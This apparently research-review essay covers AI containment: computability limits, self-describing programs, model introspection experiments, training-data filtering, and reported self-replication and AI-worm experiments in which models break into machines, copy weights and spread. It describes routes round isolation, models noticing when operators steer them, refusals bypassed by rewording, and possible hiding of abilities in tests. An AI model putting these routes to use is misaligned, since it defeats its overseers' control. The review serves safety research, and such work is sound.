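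Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the proof about harm uses the halting problem directly. A similar proof seems to work for his definition too, using a program that runs T on I without leaking anything and then outputs a secret. Fox also expects containment to prove undecidable. The AI-box games he cites are evidence about persuasion and have little bearing on computability. His example is more useful as a warning to engineers, because an operator who inspected only the answers would approve both programs.

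### Checkers that may refuse

A checker can be useful without being right every time. Alfonseca and colleagues say that even in the best case, designers will have to accept a small but positive error rate. But designers can choose whether the checker errs by letting harmful programs run or by blocking harmless ones. A cautious checker allows a program only if it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and blocks everything else, including programs it couldn't analyze in time. If its definition of harm is right and its proofs are valid, no harmful program gets through. Turing's theorem implies that such a checker will always block some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The sealed room is the extreme case, since it blocks every program.

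Designers can also write programs that a checker can handle. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct.

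Alfonseca and his colleagues anticipated this reply. They note that such proofs are available only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those used for train scheduling, and argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER answers that a system able to run any program need not run every program it encounters. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, but people have reasons for the calculations they do. Designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

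CSER seems to have the stronger argument about the theorem. It also concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, which matters more for present systems than the theorem does, because nobody writes a language model's weights line by line with a proof in mind. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he deliberately focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also thinks that partial safety does not count when human survival is at stake. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which systems people will build and how much risk they should accept.

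Melo and colleagues argue for building AI that can be checked. Common neural networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so they always finish. If every input is L bits long, someone could in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and check each answer with a judge, a program that approves or rejects it. Alignment with that judge is then decidable, but the test is infeasible in practice, since even 300 bits allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

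A method that uses fewer resources is to let the network produce its answer, then have the judge check it before release. If the judge rejects the answer, the system gives a stock reply instead. This works for any model that is certain to finish. The researchers say the main difficulty is writing the judge. The method also needs isolation, because filtering answers doesn't stop information from leaving the machine by another route while the judge is running.

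The halting problem applies again to agents, because the loop between harness and model may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps. This makes questions about the agent's behaviour answerable in principle, but the answer may still be that the agent is dangerous.

Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a sealed computer, because its memory is finite. Without input, a deterministic program on such a machine must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat. But a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 2^640,000,000,000 possible states, and a program that checks whether another will halt would need a far larger computer. Even very small programs can run for too long to simulate. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* mentions a Turing machine with six internal states, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, that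 takes more than 10^36,534 steps to halt.

### Programs that can describe themselves

The contrary program in the halting proof ran the checker on its own text, but it isn't obvious how the program obtained that text. A program cannot store a complete copy of itself, because it would also need room for the instructions that use the copy. Sipser compares this to a car factory, which must be more complicated than a car because it contains both the plans for a car and the tools to make one. By the same reasoning, a factory that built factories would apparently have to be more complicated than itself.

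Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that there is a way round this. His second recursion theorem concerns any task f that a computer can perform on the text of a program and some further input x. The theorem guarantees that there is a program z that performs the task on its own text:

z(x) = f(z, x) for every x

The task might be to print the text, measure its length or simulate the program it describes. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) ranks the theorem among the most widely useful results in logic, although Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short paper.

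The trick also works in English. Here is a version of a sentence from Sipser's lecture:

> Copy out the next phrase, then copy it again inside quotation marks: "Copy out the next phrase, then copy it again inside quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it word for word. The words outside the quotation marks are a command, and the words inside are the text it applies to. No part of the sentence refers to the whole. Sipser regards "Write this sentence" as cheating, because a Turing machine has no built-in way to refer to itself.

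A self-printing program has two parts. Part A writes out the text of part B. Part B reads that text, works out that part A is the program that would have written it, and joins the two. A contains a copy of B, but B doesn't need to contain a copy of A, so the copies don't nest endlessly.

Moschovakis gives a version of this result in which the machine starts on a blank tape, with no input, and outputs a full description of itself. It could do this under Lampson's rule of total isolation, calling no other program and remembering nothing from earlier runs. Isolation therefore cannot prevent self-description in principle, because nothing has to enter or leave.

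But the theorem proves only that people can build programs of this kind, not that any given program is one, and most are not. In Sipser's general construction, the part of the program that does the useful work appears twice, once in working form and once as quoted text. A trained network built on this plan would need to hold an encoded copy of its working weights among its other weights, along with a way to read it out. Ordinary training does not reward a network for developing either. A network can use its weights in every calculation without being able to list them, much as people use their neurons. Finding out how much trained models do know about themselves takes experiments.

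An agent that can open its own files can get its code without Kleene's theorem. Sipser says that many computer viruses read their code from the system they run on, and he suspects that others use Kleene's method. Blocking a trained model's access to its weights is therefore a real obstacle, though it would not stop a program designed to carry its own description.

Turing's theorem implies that there is no general method for working out everything a program will do from its text. This limit applies to an AI studying itself as much as to its operators. Even an AI with complete access to its weights might have to experiment on itself to find out how it behaves in some situations.

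### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

According to Tarjan (2012), in *Notes on the Recursion Theorem*, a machine that produces a description of itself can be turned into one that produces a working copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out a general design for such a self-reproducing machine by 1948. His posthumous book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), describes an imaginary machine that floats in a large container among a "practically unlimited supply" of simple parts, picks up parts and puts them together.

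*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes a design for one. A tape holds an encoded description of a machine. A building unit reads the tape and builds whatever it describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes these same three units, the result is a second machine with its own copy of the tape. Because the tape is both followed as instructions and copied as plain text, the description never has to contain a description of itself.

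*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that von Neumann considered mere self-replication trivial, since crystals do it. He wanted machines that could pass on changes and become more complex over generations, and in his design the offspring inherit changes to the tape. Similarly, if an AI altered its weights or instructions before copying itself, the copy would inherit those changes, and tests on the original might not reliably predict the copy's behavior.

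An AI needs much less machinery to copy itself than von Neumann's automaton does. The files that hold its weights and harness correspond to the tape, and an ordinary file copy replaces the copying unit. A computer that loads the files becomes the new machine, so the AI does not have to build a body. Spare processors correspond to the parts floating in von Neumann's container.

Copying inside von Neumann's container stops when the parts run out because, as he wrote, there was no question of producing matter out of nothing. He later worked out a self-reproducing machine in detail on a grid of squares. The machine and its tape took up about 200,000 squares, and an offspring would need as many again. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. His theory left out fuel and energy, which an AI's copies would also need.

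Suppose a sealed room contains 26 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the AI inside has 1,000 billion weights and occupies 13 of the processors. The other 13 have room for one full copy. If the operator had installed only 13 processors, there would be no room for a second set of weights, although several agents might still share the first. Isolation helps by keeping the AI from getting more hardware, but the number of copies that fit depends on how much hardware the operator has installed.

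An AI that could reproduce its own weights perfectly would still need a way to send them out of isolation. Von Neumann's design doesn't provide one, since the parent and offspring float in the same container and neither has a way through its wall. If the weights are already public, only an instruction to run them has to get out, and that may be a few words long.

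## Experiments on what models can learn about themselves

Kleene's theorem shows that a program can contain its own description, but language models learn about themselves in other ways. A model may have read about language models during training. It may observe its own states and habits from the inside, which researchers call introspection. It may also read its own code or records of its past behaviour, or study other models that work similarly. Isolation affects each of these sources differently.

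| Source of self-knowledge | Whether isolation removes it |
|---|---|
| Training text about language models | Only if developers keep the text out of the training data. |
| Introspection | No. |
| The AI's own code and records | Only if those files are out of its reach inside the enclosure as well as outside. |
| Work on similar models | Only if the AI has no other models to run and no reports of other people's tests on them. |

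### Knowledge from training text

In 2024 Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset to measure how much models know about themselves and their circumstances. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes it as a set of behavioural tests with seven task categories and over 13,000 questions. The survey defines a model as situationally aware if it knows facts about itself, can draw conclusions about its situation, and acts on what it knows.

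A correct answer to a question of this kind doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model might accurately call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) without inspecting anything, because its developers trained it to say so.

*Taken out of context* (2023) lists some less obvious ways a model could learn from its training data that it is a language model. The data may include transcripts of people testing how much similar models know about themselves. A model might also work out that its text comes from a small, unrepresentative fraction of the times and places in which people have used language, as it would if the model were trained mostly on the web. These are only possibilities, but the survey also describes an experiment in which models passed a test after training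 only on a description of it, with no worked examples. A published account of how a company tests its models could therefore affect how later models behave in those tests, even if nobody mentions the account to them.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

To test for introspection, researchers have to find out whether a model knows something about itself that an equally well-informed outsider does not. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test. The researchers fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on chosen examples, to answer questions about what it would do. For example, the model might see the start of a number sequence and be asked whether its next number would be odd or even. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model had only learned patterns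 from those facts, the second should have predicted the first model's behavior equally well.

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, even though nobody had told it what had changed. A natural explanation, which they did not test, is that the model internally works out what it would normally answer, then reports the property it was asked about.

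The ability was narrow and depended on training. Before it, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Models still struggled to predict anything about long outputs such as stories, and the training did not make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves. The researchers supplied the examples, so to learn the same skill, an isolated AI would need its operators' help or some way to train itself.

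Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe their own habits without being trained to do so. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring risky options, and asked them about their behavior. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the models could describe these tendencies, but *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the untrained ability unreliable.

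In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the least training that would produce this kind of self-awareness. They report that the smallest possible kind of add-on to a model's weights was enough. The self-awareness was specific to the subject of the training, so a model that could describe one of its habits could not necessarily describe another. They worry that models with this ability might be better at hiding what they can do during tests.

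Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model knows how it makes decisions. They trained models to sort items using a randomly chosen weight for each feature, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing themselves decide. That distinction matters less to an operator than to philosophers, because either way the model knows something about its own workings that it did not read anywhere.

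All these experiments gave models special training first, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' knowledge of their existing habits. The study used twelve model set-ups from six companies and nine tests of behaviour, including tests for bias, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. It measured how often each model misbehaved, or succeeded, in various situations, and compared the results with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that a prediction ranked and spaced the situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was no use.

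| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own answer, given a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
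| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers showed some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but almost none of how the models themselves differed from other systems. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at this than smaller ones. The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers, with lower rates of harmful behaviour than they gave for AI agents in general.

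These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task and asked about very short outputs. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on their own records. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before.

The table also compares three of the four sources of self-knowledge. Introspection contributed almost nothing. A model's own records helped, but they helped an outside reader more. Results from similar models helped most. An AI trying to predict its own behavior would therefore learn more from other models' test results than from introspection, and an operator can withhold those results.

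That advantage disappears when models differ a lot. In one test of whether agents keep to a policy, other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's own, with a correlation of −0.09. The models' own answers were only slightly better, at between 0.01 and 0.15, so neither method captured much of the large differences between models.

### Noticing one's own internal states

A model that predicts its own habits poorly might still detect what is happening inside it at a given moment. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by altering Claude models' activations, the temporary numbers a model calculates as it processes text. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern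 to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

To succeed, the model had to answer yes, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and place in the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

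The model noticed injected concepts much less often without the explanation beforehand. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 out of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. So an AI that nobody had warned would usually have missed this kind of interference.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It was apparently checking the word against what it had been about to say. An AI may therefore notice when operators edit its past messages.

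Later experiments found similar abilities in open-weight models and suggested that ordinary questioning underestimates them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, a version of Gemma 3 reported injections in 42 per cent of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that did. The finished assistant detected 10.8 per cent of fairly weak injections and raised no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Apparently, the assistant had learned to deny having inner states, which hid some of what it could detect.

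What a model reads can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that normally denied any injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Keeping such documents away from a model might therefore stop it from reporting injections, but probably not from detecting them, because the researchers found signs of detection in the Qwen model's inner layers even when it denied an injection.

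Models also detect an injection much more easily than they identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9 per cent at the best layer, but it identified the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. Of its wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. The models seemed to detect an anomaly and then guess the concept.

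In response to Lederman and Mahowald's control questions, Qwen at one setting agreed in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the question about injected thoughts, so there was a real effect, but any single "yes" may owe a good deal to noise. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

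Singh and colleagues doubt that even detecting an injection is introspection. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has tampered with it, so a model that detects only that something is unusual would score the same as one that recognises tampering. They added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

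In some experiments, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A re-examination of these experiments found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models had not needed to examine their own activations. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too high would pass some tests of this sort without understanding itself. Even a crude alarm could matter for containment, because an AI that could tell when its operators were steering it might act differently at those moments, even if it didn't understand what steering is.

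### How much of this is knowledge of an architecture

The models in these experiments learned very little about themselves by introspection. None discovered anything about its architecture, which includes the number and size of its layers, how they connect and the operations they carry out. In the best result with Claude, the model named a single inserted word one time in five. Lindsey notes that models can also wrongly describe how they do a calculation, even when they get the answer right.

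*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature, but any reader can notice that. A model has special knowledge of its temperature only if it judges better than someone who just reads the sentence.

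Models also lack an advantage in some areas where one might be expected. Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. That overview calls the evidence for privileged access "mixed", which is fair if it covers everything from odd and even numbers to injected thoughts, but there is hardly any evidence on architecture.

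When a model correctly explains that it consists of layers of artificial neurons, it is almost certainly drawing on text rather than introspection. This helps the case for isolation, because introspection is the one source of self-knowledge that no enclosure can cut off, and it provides little engineering knowledge. An AI that wanted to redesign itself would get much further with research papers, its own code and other models to experiment on, and operators can in principle withhold all three. Introspection may improve, since the most capable models in Lindsey's tests did best, but Blandfort and Pawar found no such trend in models' knowledge of their own habits.

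### Filtering what a model reads

A developer who wants to withhold research papers from a model has to start before training. Developers already filter training data to keep models ignorant of dangerous subjects, and the results are encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes open-weight models trained on data without certain material on biology. Filtering suits open-weight models because it is harder for users to add missing knowledge than to remove safeguards.

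*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text around them. Its filters became more effective as the models got larger, and they held up against attempts to train the unwanted abilities back in. However, the researchers had not tested models much larger than 7 billion weights, and current frontier models are far bigger.

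Filtering does much less to stop a model from learning about a subject later. The same paper warns that a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous ability from a few examples in its prompt, or from the small number that slip past the filter. Filtering alone evidently left room for improvement in *Deep Ignorance* too. According to its model list, a version that adds a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, is better at resisting attacks that work through the prompt. A filtered model can also gain access to the subject through a search tool or a user who pastes in a textbook chapter. To keep it ignorant, operators would have to control what it reads for as long as it runs.

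Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed all knowledge of AI from a model's training data and then tested what the model could work out about itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Alignment Pretraining*, which examined whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AIs that do. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, they filtered out general discussion of AI and stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data.

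The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a good and a bad action for an AI. On one set of questions, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate to 9 per cent. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests of general ability, against 0.49 for the ordinary model, so developers can remove a large share of what a small model would have read about AI with little effect on those scores.

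Tice and colleagues measured how the models would behave, not what they knew about themselves, and their filter deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in place. The models also had other ways to learn what they were. The scenarios addressed them as AI assistants, and before the tests of general ability they had trained on about two million sample conversations that showed how an assistant talks. Filtering web text can't hide a model's role if the next stage of training teaches it. The researchers still see a use for narrower filters. They suggest, for example, that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it infer when somebody is watching.

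Knowledge of AI may also be harder to keep from a model than knowledge of biology. A model has no virus to examine, but even if it has never read about AI, it can draw conclusions from the text it produces, the instructions it receives and perhaps the tools it runs. It is unclear how far it would get, since without the relevant concepts it might not know how to interpret this evidence.

### Training without modern knowledge

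A more drastic proposal is to leave out everything modern. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests raising AIs in simulated worlds where they would believe they were a kind of person. Early worlds would probably be historical or fantasy settings with little technology, because these are easier to keep consistent. Human judges would watch how the agents treated each other and could inspect their thoughts directly. Information would generally flow only out of the simulation. The agents would never learn that they were in a simulation, and would probably lack the concepts to suspect it.

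This is close to the leakproof simulation that Chalmers described, but it adds a plan for what to do afterwards. In the essay, the simulations are tests of a design. Once a design had proved kind, the developer would train it once more outside the box, ideally as the only extra cost. But that final AI would learn about the modern world, and presumably about AI, like any other model. The isolation would protect the tests, which could be valuable if agents behave well only when they know that someone is judging them. It would not stop the AI that people eventually used from studying itself.

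Researchers have already built a language model with a much simpler version of this ignorance. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained only on English text from before 1931. The training text came to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*. No text from that period describes a neural network running on an electronic computer, although some of it includes stories about robots and thinking machines.

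Even this model had some contact with the present. Its makers taught it to follow instructions using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but they also had a language model grade its answers, and the grader's preferences could have passed on some modern habits. The project also supplies a second model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on modern text. Researchers could give both models the same evidence about their situation and compare their conclusions to find out how much a model's understanding of itself depends on what it has read. Apparently nobody has tried this yet.

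A model with no knowledge later than 1930 would be of little use to most people who pay for AI. It could not write software or help with current science until somebody taught it, and that teaching would restore much of the knowledge the developer had left out.

### AI systems that work on AI

Leading developers are moving in the other direction by giving their models the code their companies run on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Some of this code belongs to the system that Claude runs in. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, the company's programming harness, had written about 90 per cent of its own code.

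An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes to the codebase for faults before anybody merges them. Once, when a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computer cluster running them. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken a person two or three days.

Much of the work involves experiments on other models. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI, without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Speeding up the code requires a model to understand in detail how training works, and much of that knowledge presumably applies to its own training.

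Anthropic has also let Claude agents research, with little human help, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment.

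That result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so an agent that studies itself by experimenting on a similar but smaller model may learn things that aren't true of itself. Anthropic's researchers have the same problem and deal with it by running further tests on larger models. An agent with the same access could do the same.

The agents study systems like themselves because that is their job, so they don't need to escape or breach anything. Isolating the company's network would leave them inside it with the code. Developers can still restrict what each agent sees, much as a firm gives its staff only the files they need. They could keep most agents away from the details of the model's design with little downside, but an agent whose task is to make training faster has to read the code that defines the model.

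## Experiments on whether models can copy themselves

To copy a model whose code it can read, an agent must still find the weights, transfer them to a machine with enough memory, install the supporting software and check that the new model responds. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether models can do this. The results depend heavily on what the researchers gave the model at the start, because an agent that already has the weights, a login and a spare processor has little left to do.

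### The first tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published early tests in 2024 and 2025. They counted an attempt as a success if a running AI created another with the same functions that kept running separately from the original. One model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. It had direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to get past any security. Most of the work was copying and running files, writing short scripts and correcting errors, which is routine for a system administrator. The tests established that a fairly small open-weight model could do it too.

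RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the parts of replication separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, setting them up on new computers and keeping the copy running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The scoring was generous, because the model had ten attempts at each task and passed if any of them worked. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

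RepliBench did not join the parts into one continuous task, and a model that can do each part may still fail at the whole. If a job has eight steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will finish about 43 per cent of the time, assuming that one mistake ends the attempt. But the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety policies, and that OpenAI's policy no longer makes a model's release depend on it.

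### Breaking in before copying

The Fudan agents already had access to the target machine, but in experiments from Palisade Research, Air and colleagues made their agents break in first. Each run of the main experiments used two isolated software environments, connected by a private network, to stand in for separate machines. One held the agent and a set of model weights. The other ran a web application with a single, fairly simple security flaw and no intrusion detection or other layers of defence. The researchers told the agent where to find the target and instructed it to break in, copy the model and harness across, and get the copy running.

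Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81 per cent of 36 runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent of 36. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of 48 runs. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is larger but from an earlier generation, succeeded in 19 per cent of 47. These samples are small, so the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent.

The figures also leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs. Refusals were not a dependable barrier, because a Qwen model that refused one description of the task might accept another.

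The researchers recorded how far each run got. Their counts for three successive Claude models, again without refusals, show where the improvement came from.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Moved the weights there | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

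Claude Opus 4 broke in every time but finished with a working copy only twice. The other 34 attempts failed because it lacked the skill to move and install the files on a machine it already controlled. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in but far better at the steps that followed. An operator who had taken the 34 failures as a sign of good isolation would have been unprepared for the newer model.

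Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first one. It broke into the second machine, copied itself there and launched the copy, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third machine then did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

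One completed chain shows that a model can copy itself from one target to the next, but not how often it would. In laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first target to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The targets had different flaws, so the decline does not show that the copies were getting weaker.

### Whose weights the models copied

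The 81 per cent figure is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, not itself. Claude could not reach its own weights, so it installed Qwen instead. If Anthropic had cut off the service during a run, the Claude agent would have stopped working, but any finished Qwen copy would have kept running.

The Claude and GPT results are therefore evidence only about skill. Air and colleagues used the hosted models to estimate what open-weight models could do once they caught up, which is a reasonable use.

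Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, meaning that the model doing the work was also the model that ended up on the new machine. Its success rate was less than half that of Opus 4.6, but its result matters more for self-replication because the model needed only one data-centre processor at each end, and no company could have stopped it by closing an account.

In some runs the agent worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and downloaded it from there instead of transferring the weights from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. A limit on outgoing data from the agent's machine would not have blocked these copies, because the large files came from a public website and only the agent's commands and some small files had to leave the machine.

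### A worm in a simulated company

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks rely on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine it finds.

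The researchers released the worm into a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. The worm started with no information about the network, but the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine and installed no active defences. They let it run for seven days without human help and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and set up copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. In some runs, the copying reached a seventh generation.

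Individual attacks succeeded only a little more than a third of the time, but the worm still spread widely because its copies could keep returning to a difficult machine until an attack worked. A barrier that stops most attempts may therefore not hold for long against many agents that can keep trying.

Some of the copies had no weights. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the whole model there. On other machines it installed only the harness, which sent prompts to a model running elsewhere. These copies would be useless if they lost their connection to every machine that held the weights, so dividing up the network would have disrupted them more than complete copies. The worm also relied on an outside connection at the start, because its first model ran outside the company network, on machines that represented earlier victims. A properly isolated network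 would have blocked that connection.

The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading published notices about them while it ran. Isolating the worm from new information would probably have prevented those attacks, but not its attacks on flaws that were already well known.

In earlier studies, researchers had concluded that models small enough to run on a single processor were too weak for this sort of attack. Guan and colleagues think that such models can reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, which the researchers' harness supplied when needed. The harness also handled routine jobs such as transferring files. If they are right, a model's failure in a test with a basic harness is poor evidence that it will fail with a better one. An operator who relies on a model's weakness would have to consider every harness that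 somebody might build for it.

### Small models on cheap devices

Complete copies in the Palisade and worm experiments needed processors that most computers don't have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a post published by Anthropic on 12 October, examined whether cheap household devices could be enough. Combining the results of several experiments, it concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. None of the experiments showed a small model completing the whole process.

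In one hardware experiment, researchers split a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes. The experiment is evidence that such devices can run a useful model, but not that a model could install itself on them, because the researchers divided up the model themselves.

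In another experiment, which tested installation, a model with 9 billion weights got a second small model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a further test, the model left notes after each attempt about what had gone wrong, for use in the next. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, without any change to the model's weights. Copies could therefore benefit from their predecessors' experience, much as the offspring of von Neumann's machine inherited changes to its tape. 量子位 reports that letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because the small model could not come up with useful questions.

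The experiment that tested the whole process used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do individual steps but not combine them.

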